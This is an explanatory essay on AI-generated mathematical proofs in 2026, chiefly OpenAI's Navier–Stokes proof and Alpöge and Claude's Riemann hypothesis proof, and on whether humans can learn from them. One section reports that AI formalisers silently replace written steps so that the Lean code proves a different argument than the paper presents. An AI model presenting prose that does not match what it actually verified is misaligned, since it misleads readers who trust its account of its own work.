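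Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa wanted the flow to lose its smoothness in a way like this, but the force lost its smoothness too. By 2023 they had proved blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but only with a rough force. The remaining problem was to find a cascade that kept the force smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's system and a rival team both appear to have done this. The rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had released their results on related equations 12 hours earlier. Both efforts relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

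To show that no smooth solution exists, the proof must exhibit a flow that blows up and also rule out a second flow, with the same start and the same force, that stays smooth. A lemma near the end of the paper therefore compares two solutions and shows that the difference between their velocities is zero.

No specialist seems to have published a detailed account of how OpenAI's vortex keeps the force smooth. The parts of the proof that people can explain are mostly ones they had discovered before the agents started.

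### "The paper is not written for humans"

Two weeks after the announcement, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper was not written for humans and "doesn't teach us much" as it stood. He complained in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, had also found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. But Gómez-Serrano thought the paper could advance the field after "some serious re-writing", so he evidently expected to find ideas in it.

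Formal checking used to take so long that a long proof was unlikely to be certified before anyone had read it closely. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) starts from a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even at the textbook rate one person would need more than three years. GPT-6 Astra formalised the pages in less than a day, without anyone having to understand the argument.

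On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Maynard, Terence Tao and Peter Scholze, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which takes time and human interaction, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). They did not reject AI but, according to Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026), worried that an accelerating supply of claims, true and false, would make it harder to check results, recognise new methods and connect them with earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed within a week. By late September, Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) counted 27 medallists, presumably because two more had signed.

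Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. He pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. The comparison is fair on size, but the people who wrote that proof could each explain their own part to the others, while mathematicians reading OpenAI's paper have to start without anyone who can explain any of it.

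OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and spread its results. Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration, joined it. The company said the group would not advise it on the pace of its research, one of the medallists' concerns.

### A certificate for a different proof

In October, mathematicians learned that the paper and the Lean code contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a school-level example of how this can happen. They gave a chatbot a bad proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and the original gives 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct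 factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. A student who took the Lean proof as support for the written argument would have learned a false factorisation.

An AI system that formalises a proof keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If a step in the written proof is wrong or awkward to formalise, the system can replace that step and still succeed.

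One mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns how to undo a derivative. The proof requires the function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is a repeating two-dimensional pattern *F*. The usual method is to break *F* into waves, each labelled by a pair of integers *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂), and divide the strength of each wave by a number proportional to (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂. For some waves this sum is close to zero. It is about −0.03 for *k* = (12, −5), for example. In the worst case, the division multiplies a wave's strength by roughly |*k*|, the size of *k*.

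The pattern *F* must therefore have very weak high-frequency waves, which it does if enough of its derivatives are bounded. Each derivative of the answer that one wants to control costs another factor of |*k*|, and each bounded derivative of *F* gains one back. To control *m* derivatives of the answer, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, which leaves

|*k*|^*m* · |*k*| · |*k*|^−(*m* + 4) = |*k*|^−3

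The number of waves of size about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* · *r*^−3 = 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean code instead leaves |*k*|^−4, which decays faster than necessary, so it requires *m* + 5 derivatives of *F* and proves a weaker statement than the one in the paper.

The second mismatch is in the comparison of two solutions. Both the paper and the Lean proof must bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference in velocity, whereas the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper cites a published theorem here, while the Lean proof takes a less direct route that needs only an easier fact.

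These differences are in supporting estimates, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues compared the documents by hand, with a chatbot's help, and found this very slow. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That claim is about all possible texts, and they were still able to compare these two.

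The mismatch matters more for someone trying to learn from the paper than it does for the theorem. The certificate gives her excellent grounds for trusting the result, but none for trusting any particular sentence of the explanation. When she gets stuck on a line, she can't assume that it is right and that she has missed something, because Lean may have checked a different line. If she looks in the code for the missing detail, she may find a detail of the other proof instead.

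### Seven hundred manuscripts and three more results

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of further manuscripts at once. The Next Web reported 722 papers, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results, and Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* gives 372 problems. These figures are compatible because they count different things, and one problem can have several manuscripts. Engadget also gives "over 700 pages", which probably should be manuscripts.

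Nobody seems to have recorded how many of these papers have been read. In one early report, posted on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". This is one reader's opinion of one paper, but he knew the problem well and wanted to read about it.

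On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and released each in a different way. The first was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves even out when averaged over time. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture only for dimensions up to three. OpenAI published the manuscript and left it for anyone interested to explain.

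The second result disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A logical formula with 100 variables, each true or false, has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible combinations, and the task is to find out whether any of them makes the formula true. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case must still grow exponentially with the number of variables. The model found the disproof on 16 October and had a Lean version a day later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026). OpenAI released this proof too, but it asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped to propose the hypothesis, to lead a group that would explain it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports that the company called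 such people "shepherds".

The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Their predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians had not proved that the theory exists as a consistent piece of mathematics. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists led by David Gross, who chose to write their own account before releasing the proof, as The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* explains. On 10 November the five said they were satisfied that the proof was correct. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they published about a million lines of computer-readable Lean but kept back the proof written for people, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

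| Result | What the public had by mid-November | Who was explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Paper and Lean code, with different arguments | Specialists had outlined the earlier strategy behind it |
| Release of 6 October | About 700 manuscripts | Individual readers, if anyone |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | Manuscript | Anyone who volunteered |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Manuscript and Lean code | Group led by Impagliazzo and Paturi |
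| Yang–Mills existence | Lean code only | Five physicists, preparing an account |

OpenAI says it doesn't yet know which method of release works best. The three results differ too much in subject and length for a fair comparison, and neither group seems to have finished its explanation.

### Bad writing, haste or hard ideas

Mathematicians might fail to understand these proofs because the writing is bad, the release came too soon, or the ideas are difficult. Only in the last case would their failure be good evidence about the limits of human learning.

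The writing was bad even before there was a race to publish. By 22 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof for the Euler equations that Lean had verified, but Buckmaster said the first version a language model produced was the most horrendous proof he had ever read. He knew the strategy it was meant to follow, so unfamiliar ideas can't have been the only problem. The two planned to rewrite it more elegantly, but then they heard that news of their work had reached OpenAI, and they published on 7 September. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers as "AI slop", though he later told NPR that the introduction at least contained all the key ideas.

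OpenAI moved even faster, publishing its Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents finished it on 5 September. With the unit distance problem, outside mathematicians had simplified the proof before the announcement, so readers never had to rely on the model's version. Publishing quickly does not make a proof harder to understand in the long run, but it leaves the work of explaining it to people other than those who release it. Others soon had the October manuscripts to explain as well. If each manuscript took a specialist a week, one person would need almost 14 years to get through them all. Seven hundred people with the right backgrounds could do it in a week, so Nguyen's village seems quite practical, but somebody would have to organise it.

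Yang–Mills is the best candidate for ideas that are hard in themselves. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, long before a language model could have made them harder to read. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, describes Balaban's programme as very complicated. But he also believes that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s, which suggests that too few people had mastered the techniques, not that the problem was beyond human ability. The five physicists' admission is also weak evidence. If they began reading on the day of the announcement, they had 15 days and would have had to read about 76 pages a day.

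The evidence suggests that the Navier–Stokes proof was hard to read mainly because of poor writing and haste. Hairer said that everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved, and specialists already had a strategy that lacked one step. Some of the difficulty may still lie in that step. Once someone has written it out properly, specialists can test this by trying to simplify it or use it on other equations.

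Buckmaster and Alpöge may provide such a test. On 20 November they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI. It is not yet clear how it is stronger, or whether specialists find it easier to follow. They had ten more weeks than for their September papers, so if the new proof is still hard to read, haste will be a less convincing explanation. The result has had little attention because Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

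## The Riemann hypothesis: from 17 million lines of code to explanations for people

When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he released Lean code but no paper. Mathematicians who wanted to understand OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, had 166 pages to start from. Within two weeks, people could explain the outline of the Riemann argument, and a second team had made the code more than 200 times shorter, but the hardest part still had no short explanation.

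### Zeros and primes

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which adds up a fraction for every whole number:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

An interactive guide, Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), gives the case *s* = 2, where the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered that multiplying one factor for each prime gives the same value:

ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 2^−*s*) × 1/(1 − 3^−*s*) × 1/(1 − 5^−*s*) × …

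The two agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so facts about the zeta function are also facts about primes.

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which correspond to points in a plane. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and it has infinitely many other zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all these other zeros have real part ½, which would put them on a single vertical line. An online database contains more than 103 billion of these zeros, all on the line, according to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), but a single exception further up would make the hypothesis false. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman released a proof that more than two thirds of these zeros lie on the line, a result that *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites.

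The Riemann hypothesis limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is 78,628, which is 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for a million. Riemann thought the hypothesis "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very likely), but he did not pursue a proof because his eight-page memoir didn't need one. This history comes from an earlier paper on the zeros that lists Claude, Anthropic's AI system, as its author.

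### Code without a paper

Alpöge worked on the proof with an unreleased version of Claude for about six weeks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that they made a breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods, and reached a more general theorem the next day. This theorem covers Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study how primes are distributed among different remainders, such as the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

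Few people had expected it so soon. According to the newsletter thezvi, Terence Tao had said five weeks earlier that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and had suggested a date of "maybe 2050".

Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He had chosen the direction by trying to combine two ideas he knew from a simpler setting, but Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Some of the methods were outside his field, and he had little time to learn them because he published only five days after the breakthrough.

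Claude's earlier paper had more than 30 pages of ordinary mathematical text, and by the time it reached readers, Alpöge and Furman had studied the result, set it in context and taken responsibility for communicating it. But other mathematicians received the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had done this work.

Some news reports say the proof is 250,000 pages long, but that figure was a joke for which Alpöge has apologised, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He had written in his announcement that his work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) took this for the length of a real transcript that he had decided not to release, and The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* was still using the figure in December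 as the equivalent of the 17 million lines. The figure is easy to believe because the code would fill about that many pages if printed at 70 lines a page. But it doesn't show how long a written proof has to be, and the longest prose account reported by early December had 1,687 pages.

### What the checks confirmed

The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof on 21 November. They used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's code is the same as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They then ran several proof checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the checks. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, Mint reports. Such proofs address worries about bugs in Lean better than having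 several versions of the kernel does, although people still have to trust whatever checked them.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files himself. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 16 years to read it all. A third checker stopped on five files that exceeded its step limit, then passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. He also tested whether he could use the theorem to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to catch a mistake in the wording.

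Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that nanoda checked all 1,484,729 declarations behind them and found no errors. Dozens of people had recompiled the code by 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

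The proof was useful to mathematicians before they understood any of its argument. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37 and points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those results now hold without that condition.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The prize has the same conditions as the one for Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge has not yet written the paper they require. In December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that its rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that it had not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a separate 940-page manuscript on the hypothesis without AI, but he says it is far from ready.

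### Why an upper limit is enough

The first half of the proof shows that a certain sum over primes never rises above a limit. The second half, which is much easier to explain, shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from this.

Mathematicians usually count primes with weights. The von Mangoldt function, Λ(*n*), equals log *p* if *n* is a power of the prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. Up to 10, for example, it counts log 2 three times (for 2, 4 and 8), log 3 twice (for 3 and 9), and log 5 and log 7 once each, for a total of about 7.83. The total up to *x* is close to *x*, and an exact formula describes the difference:

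Λ(1) + Λ(2) + … + Λ(*x*) = *x* − Σ *x*^*ρ*/*ρ* − (small terms)

The sum on the right runs over the zeros *ρ* of the zeta function. Each pair of zeros, one above the real axis and one below it, contributes a wave that rises and falls as *x* grows. If the pair has real part *β*, the wave's height grows like *x*^*β*. At *x* = 10¹², a real part of ½ gives a factor of one million and a real part of 0.6 gives about 16 million, and the gap widens as *x* grows.

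If somebody proves that the total never rises much more than √*x* above its expected value, no zero can have real part 0.6, because its wave would eventually push the total above that limit. A zero with real part 0.4 would also be impossible, since zeros off the line come in mirrored pairs and its partner would have real part 0.6. The wave would also take the total far below its expected value, but the upper limit is enough to rule out these zeros without a lower one.

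This argument is incomplete, because the other waves might cancel the bad one each time it rises. A standard tool, the Mellin transform, closes the gap by turning each wave into a pole, a point where the transformed function becomes infinite. If the total stayed below the limit forever, the rightmost pole would have to lie on the real axis. The zeta function has no zeros there that could produce such a pole, so the total must exceed the limit at some point.

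Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, sets out a version of this in a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, posted on 2 December. According to MeteoWeb, the sum she uses counts only "inert" primes, which don't factor when mathematicians enlarge the number system. With the complex numbers *a* + *bi* from the unit distance problem, 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), but 3 and 7 don't factor, so they are inert.

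Holtz also samples her sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and gives the value at *j*⁴ a weight of 4*j*³. The weight makes up for the gaps. From 10⁴ to 11⁴ is a distance of 4,641, for instance, and the weight at *j* = 10 is 4,000. The sample therefore behaves much like an average over all numbers, and any wave from a zero off the line still shows up in it. Holtz proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if, for every *ε* above zero, the result grows no faster than

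*T*^(2 + *ε*)

If *T* is the largest *j* in the sample, as the exponent suggests, then *T*² is the square root of the largest number sampled, *T*⁴. The ½ in the hypothesis would then correspond to the 2 in this limit. Holtz does not derive the limit in her note, as she says in the introduction.

### Divisibility, size and a chain of theta lifts

The limit comes from a conflict within the same mathematical objects, which are highly divisible but cannot be very large, according to the account of Rubinstein's outline in Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

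A classical argument uses the same kind of conflict on a small scale. There are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways to choose 10 people from 20. This number is divisible by 11, 13, 17 and 19, because all four primes divide 20! and none divides the denominator. A positive whole number can't be smaller than the product of different primes that divide it, so 11 × 13 × 17 × 19, which is 46,189, is at most 184,756. Taking logarithms gives an upper limit on log 11 + log 13 + log 17 + log 19. The argument gives no lower limit, so this kind of method suits a proof that needs only an upper one.

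If each prime divided the number twice, the limit on the sum of logarithms would be half as large. Such repetition, called multiplicity, can therefore make a crude limit precise, as long as the number doesn't grow too fast.

Alpöge calls his argument a descendant of one by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who used multiplicity on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. A system with *q* elements is like a clock with *q* hours, and the task is to show that an equation has about *q* solutions, with an error of about √*q*. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, *m* times over. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, so dividing the degree by *m* gives an upper limit on the number of solutions. In a simplified version the degree is *mq* + *q*, and the limit is

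(*mq* + *q*)/*m* = *q* + *q*/*m*

For *q* = 10,000, a multiplicity *m* of 1 gives a useless upper bound of 20,000 solutions, but raising *m* to 100 lowers the bound to 10,100. The bound has the right error, √*q*, when *m* is about √*q*.

A zero of a polynomial is repeated if the derivative is also zero there. For example, (*x* − 2)² is zero at *x* = 2, and so is its derivative, 2(*x* − 2). But a whole number such as 12 has no derivative, so mathematicians who wanted to use Stepanov's method on ordinary primes had no obvious substitute for multiplicity.

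The new proof gets one from theta functions. These are infinite sums such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, where *q* is now a variable and the exponents are squares. They have many hidden symmetries. Number theorists can use a theta function to convert a function with one set of symmetries into one with another set, a conversion called a theta lift. Applying further lifts to the result makes a chain. In the proof, each lift plays the role of one more unit of multiplicity.

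Alpöge expected other mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at one step, in which Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts for a von Mangoldt sum up to *X*. A sum up to one million would need about 1,000 lifts. He wrote that after the proposal he wondered what else the length could have been, and the comparison with Stepanov suggests why. In Stepanov's method, multiplicity √*q* gives an error of √*q*, so if each lift counts as one unit of multiplicity, √*X* lifts should give an error of about √*X*.

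This explains why someone might try such a chain, but not why it works. A complete explanation would have to show that the object at the end of the chain isn't zero, since zero is divisible by everything and the argument would fail. It would also have to show that the object's size stays under control through a thousand or a million lifts. Most of the difficulty is in steps like these.

### Two weeks of rewriting

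Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and expanded it to 265 pages on 22 November. He rewrote the argument for the zeta function alone, in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates about Dirichlet characters, which assign values to numbers according to their remainders. Rubinstein proves the two estimates from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright, although the Lean code establishes the inequality.

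The guide also works through the simplest case of the construction, which comes from the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure of eight. A closely related equation, *y*² = *x*³ − *x*, shows why inert primes are convenient. Whenever a prime is inert, the number of solutions on a clock with that many hours equals the prime. The equation has 7 solutions on a clock with 7 hours and 3 on a clock with 3 hours. The prime 5 is not inert, and on a clock with 5 hours the equation has 7 solutions.

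On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released two shorter versions of the code. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000, and both prove the same five theorems as the original. Rubinstein's team checked the compact edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it. Someone reading for eight hours a day, at ten seconds a line, would need 26 days to read the compact edition and 16 years to read the original.

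Most of the original 17.4 million lines were therefore unnecessary. As with Claude's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the line count wasn't good evidence that people couldn't follow the mathematics. But a shorter version isn't always easier to read, and the edition Sernau's team made for readers is four times as long as the compact one.

In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, says that at least ten summaries of the main ideas appeared within 24 hours of the announcement, but they covered only the top 15% to 20% of the proof. The rest was harder to recover and depended on the exact construction of what he calls the "theta tower". He compares it to a very deep hole that his team had to dig out layer by layer, and thinks the most valuable ideas are probably at the bottom.

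His team used Aleph, its own AI platform for mathematics. Several dozen AI agents worked for four days on a shared database, and mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to stop them getting lost in the original's messy structure. The team produced a written account of the whole proof and reorganised its logic. The team also found that key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names do not appear in the code.

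| Date in 2026 | Text | Length | How much it covers | AI involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | Whole proof | Claude |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, version 2 | 265 pages | Proof from 13 unproved hypotheses | Claude, Codex and Gemini |
| 25 November | Sernau's Lean code | 76,000 or 300,000 lines | Whole proof | Claude |
| By about 30 November | Account by the project rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | Detailed reconstruction, not fully reviewed | Extensive help |
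| By about 30 November | Bartosz Naskręcki's account | 1,155 pages | Detailed reconstruction, not fully reviewed | Extensive help |
| 2 December | Holtz's note | 6 pages | Why the limit implies the hypothesis | ChatGPT |
| By early December | Zagreb account | Not reported | Whole proof | Dozens of agents |

Naskręcki also runs a website that records who has checked which parts of the proof and guides readers through its route.

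Slijepčević says that a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole proof, but would probably need several years. This estimate is more useful than the 26 days for the compact code because it includes the time needed to work out why each line follows from the ones before. It also means that nobody could have finished checking the proof by early December.

### Explanations written with AI

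AI helped to write every text in the table. The introductory guide from Casey Dunn's laboratory at Yale, which explains the zeta function with animations, lists an AI model, Fable 5.2, as its writer. Slijepčević describes his team's work as more of an engineering feat than a mathematical one.

Readers can learn from an explanation written with AI help, but they have reason to doubt individual sentences. Lean's kernel certified the code, and nothing comparable certifies the 1,687 pages of prose. For Navier–Stokes, the argument in the paper differed from the one in the code in two places. Comparing several accounts of the Riemann proof will catch some mistakes of this kind, but the accounts may also share mistakes because people prepared them from the same code, often with the same few models.

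The length of these explanations matters more than who wrote them. Any specialist can check Holtz's six pages in a day or two, after which it doesn't matter how much ChatGPT contributed. Rubinstein's guide lists what it leaves unproved, so readers know which claims to take on trust. The two accounts of over a thousand pages cover much more of the argument, but readers will rely on them without being able to check them quickly.

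People's own contribution is clearest in what they chose to leave out. Holtz, for example, kept only one implication and used only results published before 20 November. Tracing steps to Tadić and Muić also shows some understanding, because someone had to recognise a published theorem in code that did not name it. None of this yet amounts to transfer. The organisation Axiom Math announced the method's only reported extension on 29 November. It covers zeta functions of certain larger number systems and is again a Lean proof. The proof assumes three published theorems as extra axioms, and as of 30 November nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions match the originals. The extension was not a surprise, because Alpöge had said in his announcement that he expected the method to go further.

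### New idea or wide search

In March, Tao had told an interviewer that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Nobody has yet identified a new kind of mathematics in this one. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, goes further and compares Claude's approach to the brute force of the chess computer Deep Blue. A proof is a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and in his view an AI system trained on the literature of every field can search it more widely than any person.

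Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, mapped five Lean proofs with Claude's help. They were the Riemann proof, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and proofs of three theorems that people had proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned each file of a proof to one field, based on the file's name and the names of the results in it. He then calculated how many fields each proof effectively covers, which is 12 if its steps are spread evenly over 12 fields and less if most of them fall in a few. He also calculated the share of links between steps that join two different fields. The Riemann proof scored highest on both measures, with 12 fields and 29%.

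The map is decent evidence that the proof draws on many areas, but weak evidence about how Claude found it. A Lean proof touches more fields when more of its background has to be built from scratch, whether a person or a machine had the idea. Zador also sorted the steps of two of the five proofs more roughly than those of the others, and two machine proofs are too few for a general comparison. A new connection, Tao's second possibility, would also be expected to produce this breadth. Root.cz calls the link between the distribution of primes and elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions surprising, and mathematicians would normally count such a link as an idea.

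Alpöge's description doesn't sound much like Deep Blue either. He had an analogy with Stepanov's proof, knew that multiplicity was the missing ingredient, and steered Claude towards a setting where something might replace it. Claude's proposal of √*X* lifts fits that analogy closely. But this is one participant's account, written within days of the event, and we can't tell from it how many other proposals Claude tried and dropped.

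Zador also argues that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads, so a proof too big for that may feel like a prediction without a reason. Shortening the code to 76,000 lines doesn't settle whether this proof is too big, since nobody can run that many lines in their head. Understanding also depends on more than size, as the 18-step derivation of commutativity shows.

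The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doubts that the result counts as mathematics. In The Observer, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement but not mountaineering, The Week reports. James Maynard was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Both reactions concern how people reached the result. A proof found this way can still show mathematicians how they might reach the result themselves, and Cheng's comparison leaves open whether this one did.

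Understanding AI considers it too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that will help in other areas, because it is so long, broad and rough. The proof has since become much shorter, but the caution is still justified. In the unit distance case, mathematicians were using the new method on other problems within weeks, but nobody has reported doing so with a long chain of theta lifts. The proof seems to contain an idea that people can state, replacing multiplicity with repeated lifts. Whether they can use it depends on the part of the proof that Slijepčević's team needed four days and dozens of agents to extract.

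As a test, Slijepčević hopes to use an idea from the theta tower to fill a gap in one of several elegant partial proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, each of which is missing a piece or two. The result might be what mathematicians call a "Proof from the Book", one so short and clear that it shows why the theorem is true. He believes such a proof exists and says mathematicians agree that the current proof isn't one.

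## Why finding an idea and teaching it are different tasks

To write her six pages on the Riemann hypothesis, Olga Holtz had to decide which part of the argument to explain and which published results her readers would already know. Claude could find the proof without making these choices, because a proof doesn't have to be readable for Lean to check it.

### What a teacher adds

A simple game shows the difference. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program can solve the game by working backwards from an empty pile, as Ken Thompson did with chess endgames, and store the best move for every pile of up to 100 counters. It then wins whenever a win is possible, but a pupil could lose to it many times without learning why.

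If you leave your opponent a multiple of four, you can win, because whatever she takes, you can take enough to make the two moves add up to four. She then faces a smaller multiple of four each time, until you take the last counter. A teacher has to pick this fact out of everything else that is true of the table. He would probably start with a pile of four, where the pupil can try all three moves, and go on to eight, which becomes four after each player has moved once. If the pupil can't divide yet, the teacher can arrange the counters in rows of four.

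The teacher also needs a counterexample. The program's winning moves always leave a multiple of four, so a pupil who watches it may conclude that she should leave any even number. She discovers her mistake only when she leaves six, her opponent takes two, and she faces four. The program never makes this mistake when it is winning, so the teacher has to think of the example himself.

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles got well-chosen examples, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from such examples. But nobody told the players what the examples had in common, or showed them positions where the concept would fail.

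### Can one person give another understanding?

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of six abilities, which Boyd (2015) lists in *Testifying Understanding*. Suppose the fact is that a player who faces 12 counters loses, and the reason is that her opponent can make every exchange add up to four. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out the fact from the reason and the reason from the fact, and she can do both in a similar case. If the rules allow up to four counters at a time, for example, she can work out that a player who faces 15 loses, because exchanges can now add up to five. A pupil who has only memorised "leave a multiple of four" can't work this out.

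Philosophers disagree about whether people can gain these abilities from testimony, or listening to someone who already has them. Knowledge is easy to pass on this way. For example, a tourist in Chicago can learn where a famous tower is by asking a local. Linda Zagzebski argues that understanding is different, because learners have to work it out for themselves, and a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce it. In an example from Duncan Pritchard that supports her view, a father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy now knows the cause, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

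Boyd thinks this depends on the listener. In baseball, a pitcher sometimes deliberately lets a strong batter walk to first base. Someone who knows the game well but has never seen this tactic understands it as soon as a friend mentions that the next batter is much weaker. She still has to connect this with what she knows, but that takes no more effort than making sense of the sentence. Boyd adds that a listener also has to interpret what she hears to gain ordinary knowledge, and that this doesn't stop knowledge from passing between people. He accepts that testimony may not be enough for understanding something as difficult as quantum mechanics.

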